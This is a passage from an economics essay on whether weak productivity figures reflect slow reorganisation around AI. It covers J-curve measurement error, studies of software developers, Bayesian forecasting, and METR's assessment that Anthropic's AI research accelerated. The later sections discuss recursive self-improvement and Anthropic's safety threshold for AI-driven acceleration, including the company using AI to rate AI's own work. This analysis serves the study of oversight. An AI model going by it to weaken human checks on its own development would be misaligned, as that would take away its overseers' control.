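The true gain might still be much larger than official figures show. The formula for the error in measured TFP growth multiplies three numbers, all of them uncertain for AI: unrecorded investment per dollar of recorded investment, recorded investment as a share of output, and the growth of investment minus the growth of the capital stock.

In an early calculation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much unrecorded investment would have had to accompany AI spending to explain the shortfall in output in 2017. The result was 2.7 to 4.1 times recorded AI spending, which gives an intangible multiplier of 3.7 to 5.1 when the recorded dollar itself is included. That is well below the multiplier of 10 they used for software, so this much hidden investment is not obviously unreasonable. But the calculation assumes that hidden AI investment caused the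 shortfall. It shows how much investment that explanation needs, and firms may have made far less.

AI spending is now large enough to make the error potentially serious. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% on 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. If American GDP is about $32.5 trillion, a rounded figure, this spending equals 2.2% of it. With a multiplier of 2, and no growth in the stock of AI capital, the formula gives:

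True TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (2 − 1) × 2.2% × 77% = 1.7 percentage points

However, the stock must also be growing fast, because firms bought most of it recently. Suppose they owned $1 trillion of AI capital at the start of the year, added $725 billion and wore out $225 billion. The stock would then grow by 50%, and only 27 of the 77 points of investment growth would remain in the formula. The error shrinks by almost two thirds:

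| Multiplier | Hidden investment in 2026 | Error if AI capital does not grow | Error if AI capital grows by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $73 billion | 0.17 points | 0.06 points |
| 2 | $725 billion | 1.7 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | $6.5 trillion | about 15 points | about 5 points |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the formula works best for small changes and gives rough answers at growth rates this high. The results in the last row are also implausible. Hidden investment of $6.5 trillion would equal a fifth of American GDP. Nonfarm businesses produce about three quarters of GDP and pay about 53% of their output to employees, so the hidden investment would equal about half of their total spending on staff. Firms can't have half their workforce redesigning processes around AI when most executives report no change in employment or productivity.

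The multiplier of 10 doesn't suit this spending because it came from firms that bought computers for their own use. Most of the $725 billion is spending by companies that supply AI to others. A cloud company that opens its twentieth data centre already knows how to run one and doesn't have to retrain its accountants or reorganise its sales team. Its customers have to do that work, and they mostly rent AI instead of buying it. Some of the data centres and customers are also outside the United States, and the total includes assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. A multiplier close to 1 is more plausible for this kind of spending.

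Customers' spending on AI is closer to the spending that should go with reorganisation. If press reports are right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose by about $75–105 billion between the end of 2025 and September 2026. If each extra dollar of revenue came with a dollar of unrecorded spending on training and redesign, hidden investment rose by the same amount, or 0.2–0.3% of American GDP. Excluding revenue from foreign customers and personal use would lower this estimate, as would allowing for hidden assets already in use. Including other AI companies' customers would raise it.

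Measured productivity growth could therefore quite possibly be wrong by a few tenths of a percentage point a year, which would matter when growth is only about 2%. For the error to reach several points, firms would have to be reorganising on a scale that no survey has found.

The formula also conflicts with the idea that the harvest phase has begun. In the model, official figures start to overstate productivity growth only when hidden investment grows more slowly than the stock of hidden assets. If hidden investment follows recorded spending, AI was still far from that point in 2026. Official figures should therefore still be understating growth, even if some firms have already started to benefit. Rock's explanation could avoid the conflict, since firms may have finished reorganising around older machine learning while only starting to do so for generative AI. However, he and Brynjolfsson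 have not shown that firms have finished the earlier reorganisation.

The error could change sign soon. If AI investment grows by only 20% in 2027 while the stock of AI capital grows by 40%, official figures would overstate TFP growth by about half a percentage point, assuming a multiplier of 2. Measured productivity could accelerate simply because companies had slowed the growth of their spending, and many people would probably take it as proof that AI had started to pay off.

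### What strong or weak growth would prove

Strong productivity growth could come from AI without any J-curve. If firms can use a chatbot profitably within weeks, productivity may rise as soon as they adopt it, with no early dip and no build-up of unrecorded assets. Young American manufacturers gained from AI in this way. Growth could also come from more equipment per worker, or from causes unrelated to technology. The figures would support the J-curve in particular only if TFP rose after a period of heavy unrecorded investment and firms that invested earlier gained sooner.

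Weak growth would be equally inconclusive. Syverson points out that official figures may have understated productivity for well over a decade with other technologies, so slow measured growth alongside wide adoption doesn't show that AI has no effect. He thinks it is too early to say with much precision where the United States is on an AI J-curve. Measured growth would also be weak if AI systems lacked abilities that jobs require, or if the true gain were small.

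This makes the J-curve difficult to test with national productivity figures alone, because weak growth can be explained as the investment phase and strong growth as the later returns. A fair test would need a separate measure of what firms spend on reorganising around AI, taken before the productivity figures are published. Researchers could then use the model to predict when measured growth should be too low or too high. Belgian researchers already have invoices that record part of this spending, but the United States has no comparable series.

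## Whether AI will be absorbed faster than electricity or computers were

Slow reorganisation can explain weak results only for as long as it could plausibly take. Electric motors supplied 5% of factory power about 20 years before the productivity surge of the 1920s. If firms need that long to reorganise around AI, weak productivity figures in 2026 are almost no guide to its eventual effect. If they need two years, firms that started using chatbots in 2023 should be seeing results by now.

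### Reasons for a shorter delay

Firms can use AI through the computers and internet connections they already have, whereas they had to wait for new power stations and machine tools to use electric power. AI companies and cloud providers pay for the new data centres, so a customer can start with a subscription. Staff give instructions in ordinary language, so they need far less training to begin than the first users of office computers did.

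AI can also do part of the reorganising, which electric motors could not. For example, an insurer can use an AI system to write much of the software that connects the system to the insurer's old databases, and to draft claims rules from thousands of past decisions. The economist Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can fix a slow process as long as it doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

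New firms have no old processes to replace, so they can organise their work around AI from the start. Young American manufacturers gained from earlier kinds of AI, while old ones lost. But start-ups take years to grow large enough to affect national output.

### Reasons for a longer delay

Liability and regulation may keep people checking an AI system's decisions long after it has become very good at making them. Scattered data can also be a serious obstacle to adoption. A company's records may sit in a dozen databases that identify the same customer by different numbers, with the exceptions buried in old emails.

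Staff may resist AI because they distrust the systems or fear for their jobs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites two companies that pressured employees to use it. Shopify made using AI effectively a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase fired engineers who didn't adopt the tools.

AI systems also change before firms have finished adapting to them. The software company that He and colleagues studied was using the coding tool Cursor by February 2025, added Claude Code that summer and dropped Cursor a year after adopting it. Anthropic released three major models in the last eight months of the study. Firms that expect such changes may put off expensive redesigns. At this company, however, output rose throughout, so most of what developers had learned from one tool was probably still useful with the next.

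### Individual use and organisational use

By October 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, about a quarter of American firms used AI, according to Census data. American factories took ten years to go from 5% to 25% electric drive. This comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because the electric share measured how much of a factory's work electric motors did, whereas the Census share counts any firm that uses AI at all.

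Individual use can spread without organisational use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found workers using AI at firms that had not adopted it, and firms that had adopted it whose workers did not use it for their own tasks. Among firms with AI, 66% used it to help people with existing tasks and only 2% had reduced employment because of it. Firms that used AI more broadly performed better. Employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI into business functions or invested in changing their operations. Workers' own use of AI had no such association with employment once the study controlled for those changes. Better-run firms may integrate AI more widely, but the pattern suggests that a firm's use of AI and its workers' use have different effects.

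Chatterji and colleagues analysed ChatGPT Enterprise records, which show how far use has spread inside organisations that pay for AI. Six months after the average firm adopted the product, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of its weekly users, and managers and directors about 24%. In a given week, more than half of users used it for help with documents or technical writing. Nearly all the text came from ordinary chatbot use, not from agents that carry out longer tasks on their own.

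Early-career workers sent the chatbot eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. Managers and executives, who have the most authority to redesign processes, sent fewer than average, although one question from an executive could matter more than many from a trainee. Large companies used the product less per employee than smaller ones. Chatterji and colleagues did not measure output or changes in routines, so their data can't show how many firms had moved beyond individual use.

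AI use accelerated in early 2026 at both old and new customers, which suggests that better models or new features caused much of the acceleration. If firms were slowly learning to use AI, one would instead expect each firm's use to grow with the time since it adopted.

### A software company that set out to double its output

Software development should show the effects of AI early, because developers adopted it quickly and leave digital records of their work. The company that He and colleagues studied makes customer-support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within a year by using AI, and the company set no limit on their spending on the tools. It measured productivity as the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes, usually for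 a colleague to review before it is merged into the product.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Almost none of the increase came when the announcement was made. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. By comparing developers with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level, which is their preferred figure. In a less strict comparison, output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of use and 2 times after nine.

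The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 to 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. However, developers do not seem to have gamed the target, since the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests that fixed bugs increased more than those that added features, and He and colleagues could not tell whether AI had written the bugs.

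Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The same developers had the same tools in both, so something about older code makes AI less useful. Part of the reason may be that newer repositories use more modern programming languages.

The company had to change how it checked code. Pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half.

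| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

In this example, AI did part of the reorganising in less than a year. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, though slower damage would not yet appear. Reviewing code also teaches people how the rest of the product works. If fewer people learn this, the company is using up an asset that its accounts never recorded. Output would then look better than it is until the company needed the lost knowledge, which is the reverse of the J-curve's error.

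The company's gains came much faster than the measured returns on computers, which rose over five to seven years, and its output did not fall at first. But He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually keen on AI. They also had no measure of what the extra code was worth. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times.

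### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active a year earlier. The table shows the change about five to seven months after adoption. A commit is a small saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version of the software that other people can install.

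| Stage | Autocomplete, which suggests code as people type | Agents that work alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Unsupervised agents added commits equal to another 34% of a developer's earlier total. With all three kinds of tool combined, commits rose by about 180% but releases by only 30%, which is the study's main result. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the unsupervised agents could not publish releases and so added only to commits. Without them, commits still rose by about 140%.

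The release figure also combines very different results for different tools. Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, while those who adopted the equivalent tools from GitHub and OpenAI published hardly any more. Claude Code may be better, or it may attract more skilled developers.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the human work stays the same, the next stage's output grows by this factor:

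(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase from the stage before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of that input can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. The low σ means that a pile of extra code is a poor substitute for someone to review it. With these values, the formula gives:

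| Increase in the first stage | One stage later | Two stages later | Three stages later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | +43% | +25% | +17% |
| Ten times as much | +59% | +32% | +20% |
| Unlimited | +59% | +32% | +20% |

Beyond a certain point, faster coding alone brings no further gain, but this limit applies only while AI is confined to the first stage. When Demirer and colleagues used the same values to predict the effect of agents, their predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two thirds too low. Agents apparently do some of the later work too, so the bottleneck moves as the tools improve.

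### Why releases lag behind code

Slow reorganisation, missing abilities and low demand could each explain why so much more code leads to so few extra releases. They would leave different traces:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reorganisation | Among firms with the same AI tools, those that redesign review and testing release more | Dated records of process changes at many firms |
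| Missing ability | Releases rise soon after a better model arrives, even where the process stays the same | Logs of which model each developer used, and of defects found later |
| Low demand | Developers run out of requested work, or people don't use what they release | Backlogs of requests, and sales and use of each product |

Some evidence, including from the company with the doubling target, suggests that code review is a bottleneck, which would fit slow reorganisation. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) also cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%, while firms delivered software no faster. The paper relies partly on industry reports, so this result deserves less weight. The bottleneck could also reflect AI's limited ability, because reliably correct code would need less checking.

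Demirer and colleagues have more direct evidence that model ability matters. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits was stable for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that better models rather than practice caused most of the later growth. The timing is suggestive, but He and colleagues found that this kind of inference can mislead. They tested for a jump in August 2025, a month with no new model, and found one as large as at the real releases. Use at their company was climbing so steeply that a test at almost any date would have found a jump.

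Evidence on demand comes from app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have not found them yet. People have limited time for apps, so app stores are also a poor guide to demand for business software. The study does not cover software that firms write for their own use, such as an insurer's redesigned claims system.

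The gap in releases is therefore good evidence that some later stage limits output, but it doesn't show that firms only need time to reorganise. Releases also built up gradually after adoption, so a seven-month follow-up may miss some of the gain. Since November 2025, a new Census Bureau survey has asked firms about AI-related training, changes to workflows and new investment in technology, and has asked non-users why they don't use AI (Grundy and Breaux 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). If economists can link the answers to later sales, they could test whether firms that reorganised earlier gained more.

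### Firms founded around AI

If old processes are the main obstacle, firms built around AI should do much better than others with the same technology. Kim and Koning compared such start-ups with others of the same age and industry in *AI-Native Firms* (2026). Their main sample is nearly 2,900 companies that went through the start-up programme Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024. The AI firms had 25% fewer employees but similar valuations. They had flatter hierarchies, with a larger share of engineers and smaller shares of managers and entry-level staff.

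Equal valuations with 25% fewer people mean about 33% more value per employee. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports a size difference of only 12% in a broader sample of venture-funded companies, which would make the advantage about 14%. Both figures are modest for firms with no old processes to replace, although companies founded by 2024 started before today's coding agents existed.

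Valuations are also a poor substitute for revenue, because investors have been paying high prices for companies connected with AI. Even revenue per employee would overstate these firms' productivity if they spend on computing what others spend on wages. A fairer measure would compare a firm's output with the total cost of its staff and AI.

The AI firms may also have needed fewer people anyway. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that their staff are more senior and more often from elite universities and based in Silicon Valley. Well-connected founders may choose AI because investors want it. Kim and Koning also find that start-ups save on staff mainly by building AI into the product they sell, not by using it in their own work. A company that sells an automated legal assistant may need few lawyers, but a law firm can't copy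 its structure without changing what it sells.

Even so, start-ups could shorten the national delay by taking customers from older firms. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026) describes research finding that venture-capital firms made smaller investments in more companies and that growth depended less on payroll size. The evidence for fast absorption would be stronger if these start-ups won a large share of an established industry's sales at lower total cost.

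### How long the delay could last

The table applies three earlier delays to AI, starting from the release of ChatGPT and from February 2025, when GitHub launched what Demirer and colleagues regard as the first widely used coding agent.

| Length of delay | From ChatGPT, November 2022 | From coding agents, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months, for pull requests to double at one company | August 2023 | November 2025 |
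| 5–7 years, for returns on computers inside firms | Late 2027 to late 2029 | Early 2030 to early 2032 |
| 20 years, for electric power from 5% of factory drive | 2042 | 2045 |

Nine months is too short for most firms to absorb AI, since that figure comes from code written at an unusually willing company. Twenty years seems too long for office work in general, because old buildings and expensive power caused much of the delay with electricity. Five to seven years is a reasonable guess for an established firm that uses AI seriously, though the figure comes from a single study of computers. Hospitals, courts and other heavily regulated organisations could take much longer.

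As with the earlier technologies, how fast AI seems to be absorbed depends much on the starting date. A firm that bought chatbots in 2023 and coding agents in 2025 has arguably started twice, and anyone who restarts the count with every new model will always conclude that it is too early to judge. In software, one could avoid this by fixing the start at February 2025 and checking in 2030 whether releases and revenue per developer have risen at the firms that adopted agents first.

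## How far a forecaster may discount weak field measures

Anyone forecasting AI's progress in late 2026 has to interpret weak field measures long before a delay of five or seven years could have ended. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, to calculate how much a disappointing productivity figure should lower their estimate of what AI systems can do.

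### Bayes' rule and a disappointing figure

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that today's AI systems are highly capable, meaning that they could do most of the work in a typical office job if given the task and the information it requires. She then learns that productivity growth is weak. She thinks weak growth is 90% likely if AI is not highly capable and 10% likely if it is.

Imagine 200 worlds that match what she knew before the figure came out. AI is highly capable in 100 of them, and growth is weak in 10 of those. In the other 100, growth is weak in 90. So 100 worlds have weak growth and AI is highly capable in only 10 of them. Her belief should fall from 50% to 10%. As a formula:

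Belief after weak figures = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is her starting belief, a is the chance of weak figures if AI is highly capable, and b is the chance of weak figures if it isn't.

Now suppose the forecaster is sure that slow reorganisation would hold back measured growth even if AI were highly capable, so she raises a, the probability of weak growth in that case, from 0.1 to 0.7. Weak growth then occurs in 70 of the 100 worlds with highly capable AI and in 160 worlds overall, so seeing it lowers her belief that AI is highly capable only to 70/160, or 44%.

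If she gives delay a 50% chance of applying, a is 0.4, halfway between 0.1 and 0.7, and her belief falls to 40/130, or 31%. That is more than the 27% she would get by averaging 10% and 44%, because weak figures also make delay more likely. Of the 40 worlds where AI is highly capable and growth is weak, 35 have a delay. So if she still believes AI is highly capable after seeing the figures, she should be nearly 90% sure that delay explains them, and should expect to find firms reorganising.

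The table also shows what she should conclude from strong figures, whose chance is 1 minus the chance of weak ones.

| Her view of delay | Chance of weak figures if AI is highly capable | Belief after weak figures | Belief after strong figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not apply | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| As likely as not to apply | 0.4 | 31% | 86% |
| It certainly applies | 0.7 | 44% | 75% |
| It hides everything | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

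Weak figures never raise the forecaster's belief above her starting point of 50%. Discounting them moves her back towards 50%, and discounting them completely only returns her there, because she has learned nothing in AI's favour. This holds even under the strict J-curve, in which heavy unrecorded investment lowers measured productivity. Firms invest more in technology that works, but they also invest heavily in technology that they wrongly expect to work. In any case, the evidence would be the investment, not the weak figures.

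A forecaster who discounts weak productivity measures because of delay should also discount strong ones. If delay would probably have hidden AI's benefits, a productivity boom is less likely to have been caused by AI, so it should raise her belief in those benefits to 75% instead of 90%.

The calculation can't determine what probability the forecaster should have started with. If delay certainly applies, someone who was 90% confident because of METR's chart ends at about 88%, and someone who began at 10% ends at 8%. They still disagree almost as much as before and need other evidence to resolve the disagreement.

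### Which measures a delay can excuse

A value of 0.7 is too high for some field measures and too low for others. The table rates how far mismeasurement, adjustment cost and slow adoption could each produce a weak result even if AI were highly capable. The probabilities are rough judgments, and the last column is again calculated from even odds that AI is highly capable and a 0.9 chance of weak results if it is not.

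| Field measure | Mismeasurement | Adjustment cost | Slow adoption | Chance of a weak result if AI is highly capable | Belief after a weak result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National TFP | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | 0.85 | 49% |
| Firm profits | Strong where firms retrain staff | Strong | Strong, except at heavy users | 0.7 | 44% |
| Adoption | None | Weak | Strong | 0.5 | 36% |
| Trial on a single task | None | Weak | None | 0.2 | 18% |
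| Whole project given to AI alone | None | None | None | 0.1 | 10% |

So far, national TFP is almost useless as evidence against AI capability. If a quarter of firms use AI and it has made them 4% more productive, as Aldasoro and colleagues estimated for Europe, national productivity is about 1% higher. Spread over four years, that is 0.25 percentage points a year, less than the Bureau of Labor Statistics often adds or removes when it revises a quarterly figure. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, is convinced by a few case studies that AI has raised productivity in specific businesses, but he thinks the national data can't yet show whether it has any effect.

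Profits are somewhat more informative because heavy users can be examined separately. The cost of retraining can explain low profits only at firms that are retraining their staff. If the same delay holds down both profits and TFP, low figures for the two are not independent evidence, and a forecaster who has already lowered her belief because of one should lower it by less than the full amount for the other.

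A forecaster has to be more careful about discounting low adoption, because slow adoption cannot explain a figure that measures it. She has to ask why firms hold back. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, companies that had not invested were about as likely to blame immature technology as untrained staff, so she can discount perhaps half of a low adoption figure as the result of slow organisational change.

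A weak result is much harder to explain away in a trial that times workers on one task, because everyone in the treated group has the tool and accounting rules don't affect the measured times. Participants may still be learning to use AI, which matters if the trial lasts a week and the benefits take months. But the table probably overstates how much a weak result should worry the forecaster, because even a modest tool can speed up a single task. The insurer's claims handler, for example, saved a quarter of her time with a tool that could not have done her job. If the chance of a weak result without highly capable AI is 0.5 instead of 0.9, a weak result lowers the forecaster's belief that AI is highly capable to 29%, and a strong one raises it only to 62%.

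When a customer gives an AI system a whole project with the necessary information and then judges the result, there is no human process to reorganise, so a failure means the system lacked an ability. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that Claude's success rate in real use falls as tasks get longer, much as it does in tests like METR's. This similarity is mildly reassuring about the tests, but it is little help in judging whether they overstate AI ability. Naam's claim that systems inside OpenAI and Google reliably complete only tasks of a few minutes is more damaging to the tests, since slow reorganisation does not explain it. Missing information still could, because real tasks often depend on facts that nobody wrote down.

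### Capability forecasts and economic forecasts

A capability forecaster who discounts weak field results because firms reorganise slowly must add the same delay to any economic forecast. Suppose someone expects AI systems that can do most office work by 2030. If established firms need five to seven years to reorganise, as they seem to have needed with computers, the large effect on output would come in 2035–2037. If they need twenty years, as they did with electric power, it would come in 2050.

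A forecaster who blames weak figures in 2026 on a delay of several years cannot consistently predict that a system released in 2030 will transform the economy in 2031, unless she has a reason to expect the later system to spread faster. She might argue that a full substitute for a worker requires little redesign, or that the redesign firms are doing now will still be useful in 2030. Both are possible, but the weak figures of 2026 are not evidence for either.

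The precedents also give reason to expect a limited effect. Syverson estimates that past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Some AI enthusiasts expect 5 to 10 points a year, which he says no whole economy has experienced. A forecaster who expects AI to follow electricity's timetable should therefore expect a boom roughly as large as electricity's, unless she has separate grounds for expecting more.

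Slow economic returns could also delay progress in AI capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next systems more capable. If customers lose patience before they have finished reorganising, AI companies will have less to spend. Weak field results would then delay more capable systems, even though they were poor evidence about current ones. But Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop can run on a single AI company's revenue, without any visible change in national output. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in 2026, so weak national productivity had not broken the loop.

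### AI developers as the hard case

AI developers have few of the usual reasons to adopt AI slowly. They get new models before anyone else, their staff understand the systems, and faster research is worth a great deal to them. If AI could do much of AI research and they still gained nothing from it, slow reorganisation would be a poor explanation.

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of AI involvement in research and development, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates tasks on a scale created by the research group Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more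 than 90% of the work, doing large parts of it under close direction, but isn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its R&D work measure how the company works, not how fast its research advances. If Claude leads a quarter of the work but the rest limits the pace, research gets no faster. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company had no standard method to follow and used AI to help rate AI's work, which it acknowledges is a risk.

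Even at Anthropic, people could not review code fast enough as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Like the firm that sold reports, Anthropic could gain little more from faster writing until checking sped up too.

### From no doubling to an apparent doubling

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for what it calls dramatic acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI, not from more computing power or other resources (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop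 their own successors.

In early autumn the hard case seemed to favour the sceptics, because an expert company used AI in nearly all its research but reported no sustained doubling of progress from it. METR then examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and saw test results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, reached a different conclusion. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

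| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity with the latest internal model | about 12 times |
| METR's overall judgment of progress on well-specified tasks | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 documentation, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
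| METR's estimate when it includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The first four rows follow Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the last two come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The staff estimates deserve little weight. They come from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR called them very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual staff do. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

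METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, which is just short of the threshold if that is read strictly as a doubling due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

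Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anyone who looks only at released models can still argue, as thezvi concedes, that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace did not change. Anthropic had commercial incentives in both directions, because it was about to sell shares to the public but had also promised stricter security once it reached the threshold. METR takes no payment from AI companies, which makes its judgment more credible than Anthropic's.

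A more basic problem with using this result to discount weak field measures is that METR measured progress mainly by benchmark scores on tasks that are easy to check. METR acknowledged that its index may exaggerate real improvement. The dispute over field measures is largely about whether such scores overstate what AI can do at work. If they do, a faster rise in the scores doesn't show that systems are becoming useful at the same rate.

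Still, the assessment should raise a forecaster's estimate of how much AI can contribute to AI research. It also suggests that a well-placed user can benefit in much less than five years. Anthropic's trend steepened around October 2025, only months after coding agents came into wide use, although METR thinks other causes played a large part at first. If a software company used AI just as heavily and still had no gains after several years, slow reorganisation would be a weak explanation.

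### Whether faster research feeds on itself

A doubled pace of progress is different from a pace that keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues study when AI progress would speed up without more researchers or chips. Suppose researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by 1%, so that training a system of a given ability takes about 1% less computing. The saving makes the next system more capable, and that system helps improve the algorithms again. If this further improvement is more than 1%, each round is bigger than the last and progress accelerates, but if it is less, the effect dies away.

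The size of the further improvement is a product of three responses:

response of capability to better algorithms × response of research effort to capability × response of algorithms to research effort

Progress accelerates by itself when this product exceeds 1. Using existing data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this happens if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At 9%, research productivity doubles every eight points, but it would need to double every five for progress to accelerate by itself.

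The calculation is rough because the 9% rests on reported gains among AI engineers, the kind of evidence METR trusts least, and because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, and they wrote in September, before METR published its assessment, so there is some reason to think 9% is now too low.

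Their model also explains how a speed-up could stop. Suppose training an AI system involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, the total would fall by only half. Progress would be fast for a while and then slow down until AI could improve the other process too. METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to block progress within a year, but it changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the assessment and isn't confident in the result.

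Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation is superintelligence within a year. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives a reason not to assume that it will compound, but their margin of error is too wide to rule out compounding.

A useful distinction for interpreting field measures is between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise output across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, for example because data on ordinary office work remained scarce. Anthropic's research could then speed up every year while insurers still struggled to automate claims. In that case, weak results at insurers would be accurate evidence about broad capability, and a forecaster would be wrong to dismiss them because Anthropic's research was speeding up. Faster research might find a way to give AI the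 missing abilities, but Patel finds it very implausible that systems unable to learn as children do will discover how to build ones that can.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that "automatability does not imply automation". AI could match human researchers at the same cost while companies or regulators kept people in their jobs. Forecasters should therefore specify whether they are predicting when AI will be able to do the work or when it will actually replace people, because the two dates may be years apart.

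### The charge that delay can excuse any result

Critics of the J-curve argument, including Patel, suspect that its supporters will explain away any disappointing result. Syverson does not accept slow measured growth as proof that AI has no effect, which is reasonable for national statistics. But if a supporter applied the same reasoning to every measure and never set a date by which gains should appear, no evidence could count against the argument.

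Someone who says delay hides everything is at least consistent if she ignores strong figures as well as weak ones. The mistake is to excuse a weak year as the investment phase and then cite the next strong quarter as proof of AI's power. Supporters can avoid it by making dated predictions, with a result for each that would count against them. These are some they could make now:

| By the end of | Expected if slow reorganisation explains the weak results | Result that would count against it |
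|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Firms that use AI heavily spend at least 2% of revenue on retraining and redesign, and the share is rising | Such spending is small or flat |
| 2028 | Among firms with the same AI systems, those that redesigned their work by 2026 have gained more revenue per worker | Redesign makes no difference, and gains follow the release of better models |
| 2029 | Firms that began serious use in 2023 are more productive than similar firms that started later | Early starters have no advantage |
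| 2032 | TFP has grown faster for several years in most industries that use AI heavily | Faster growth is confined to companies that build or sell AI |

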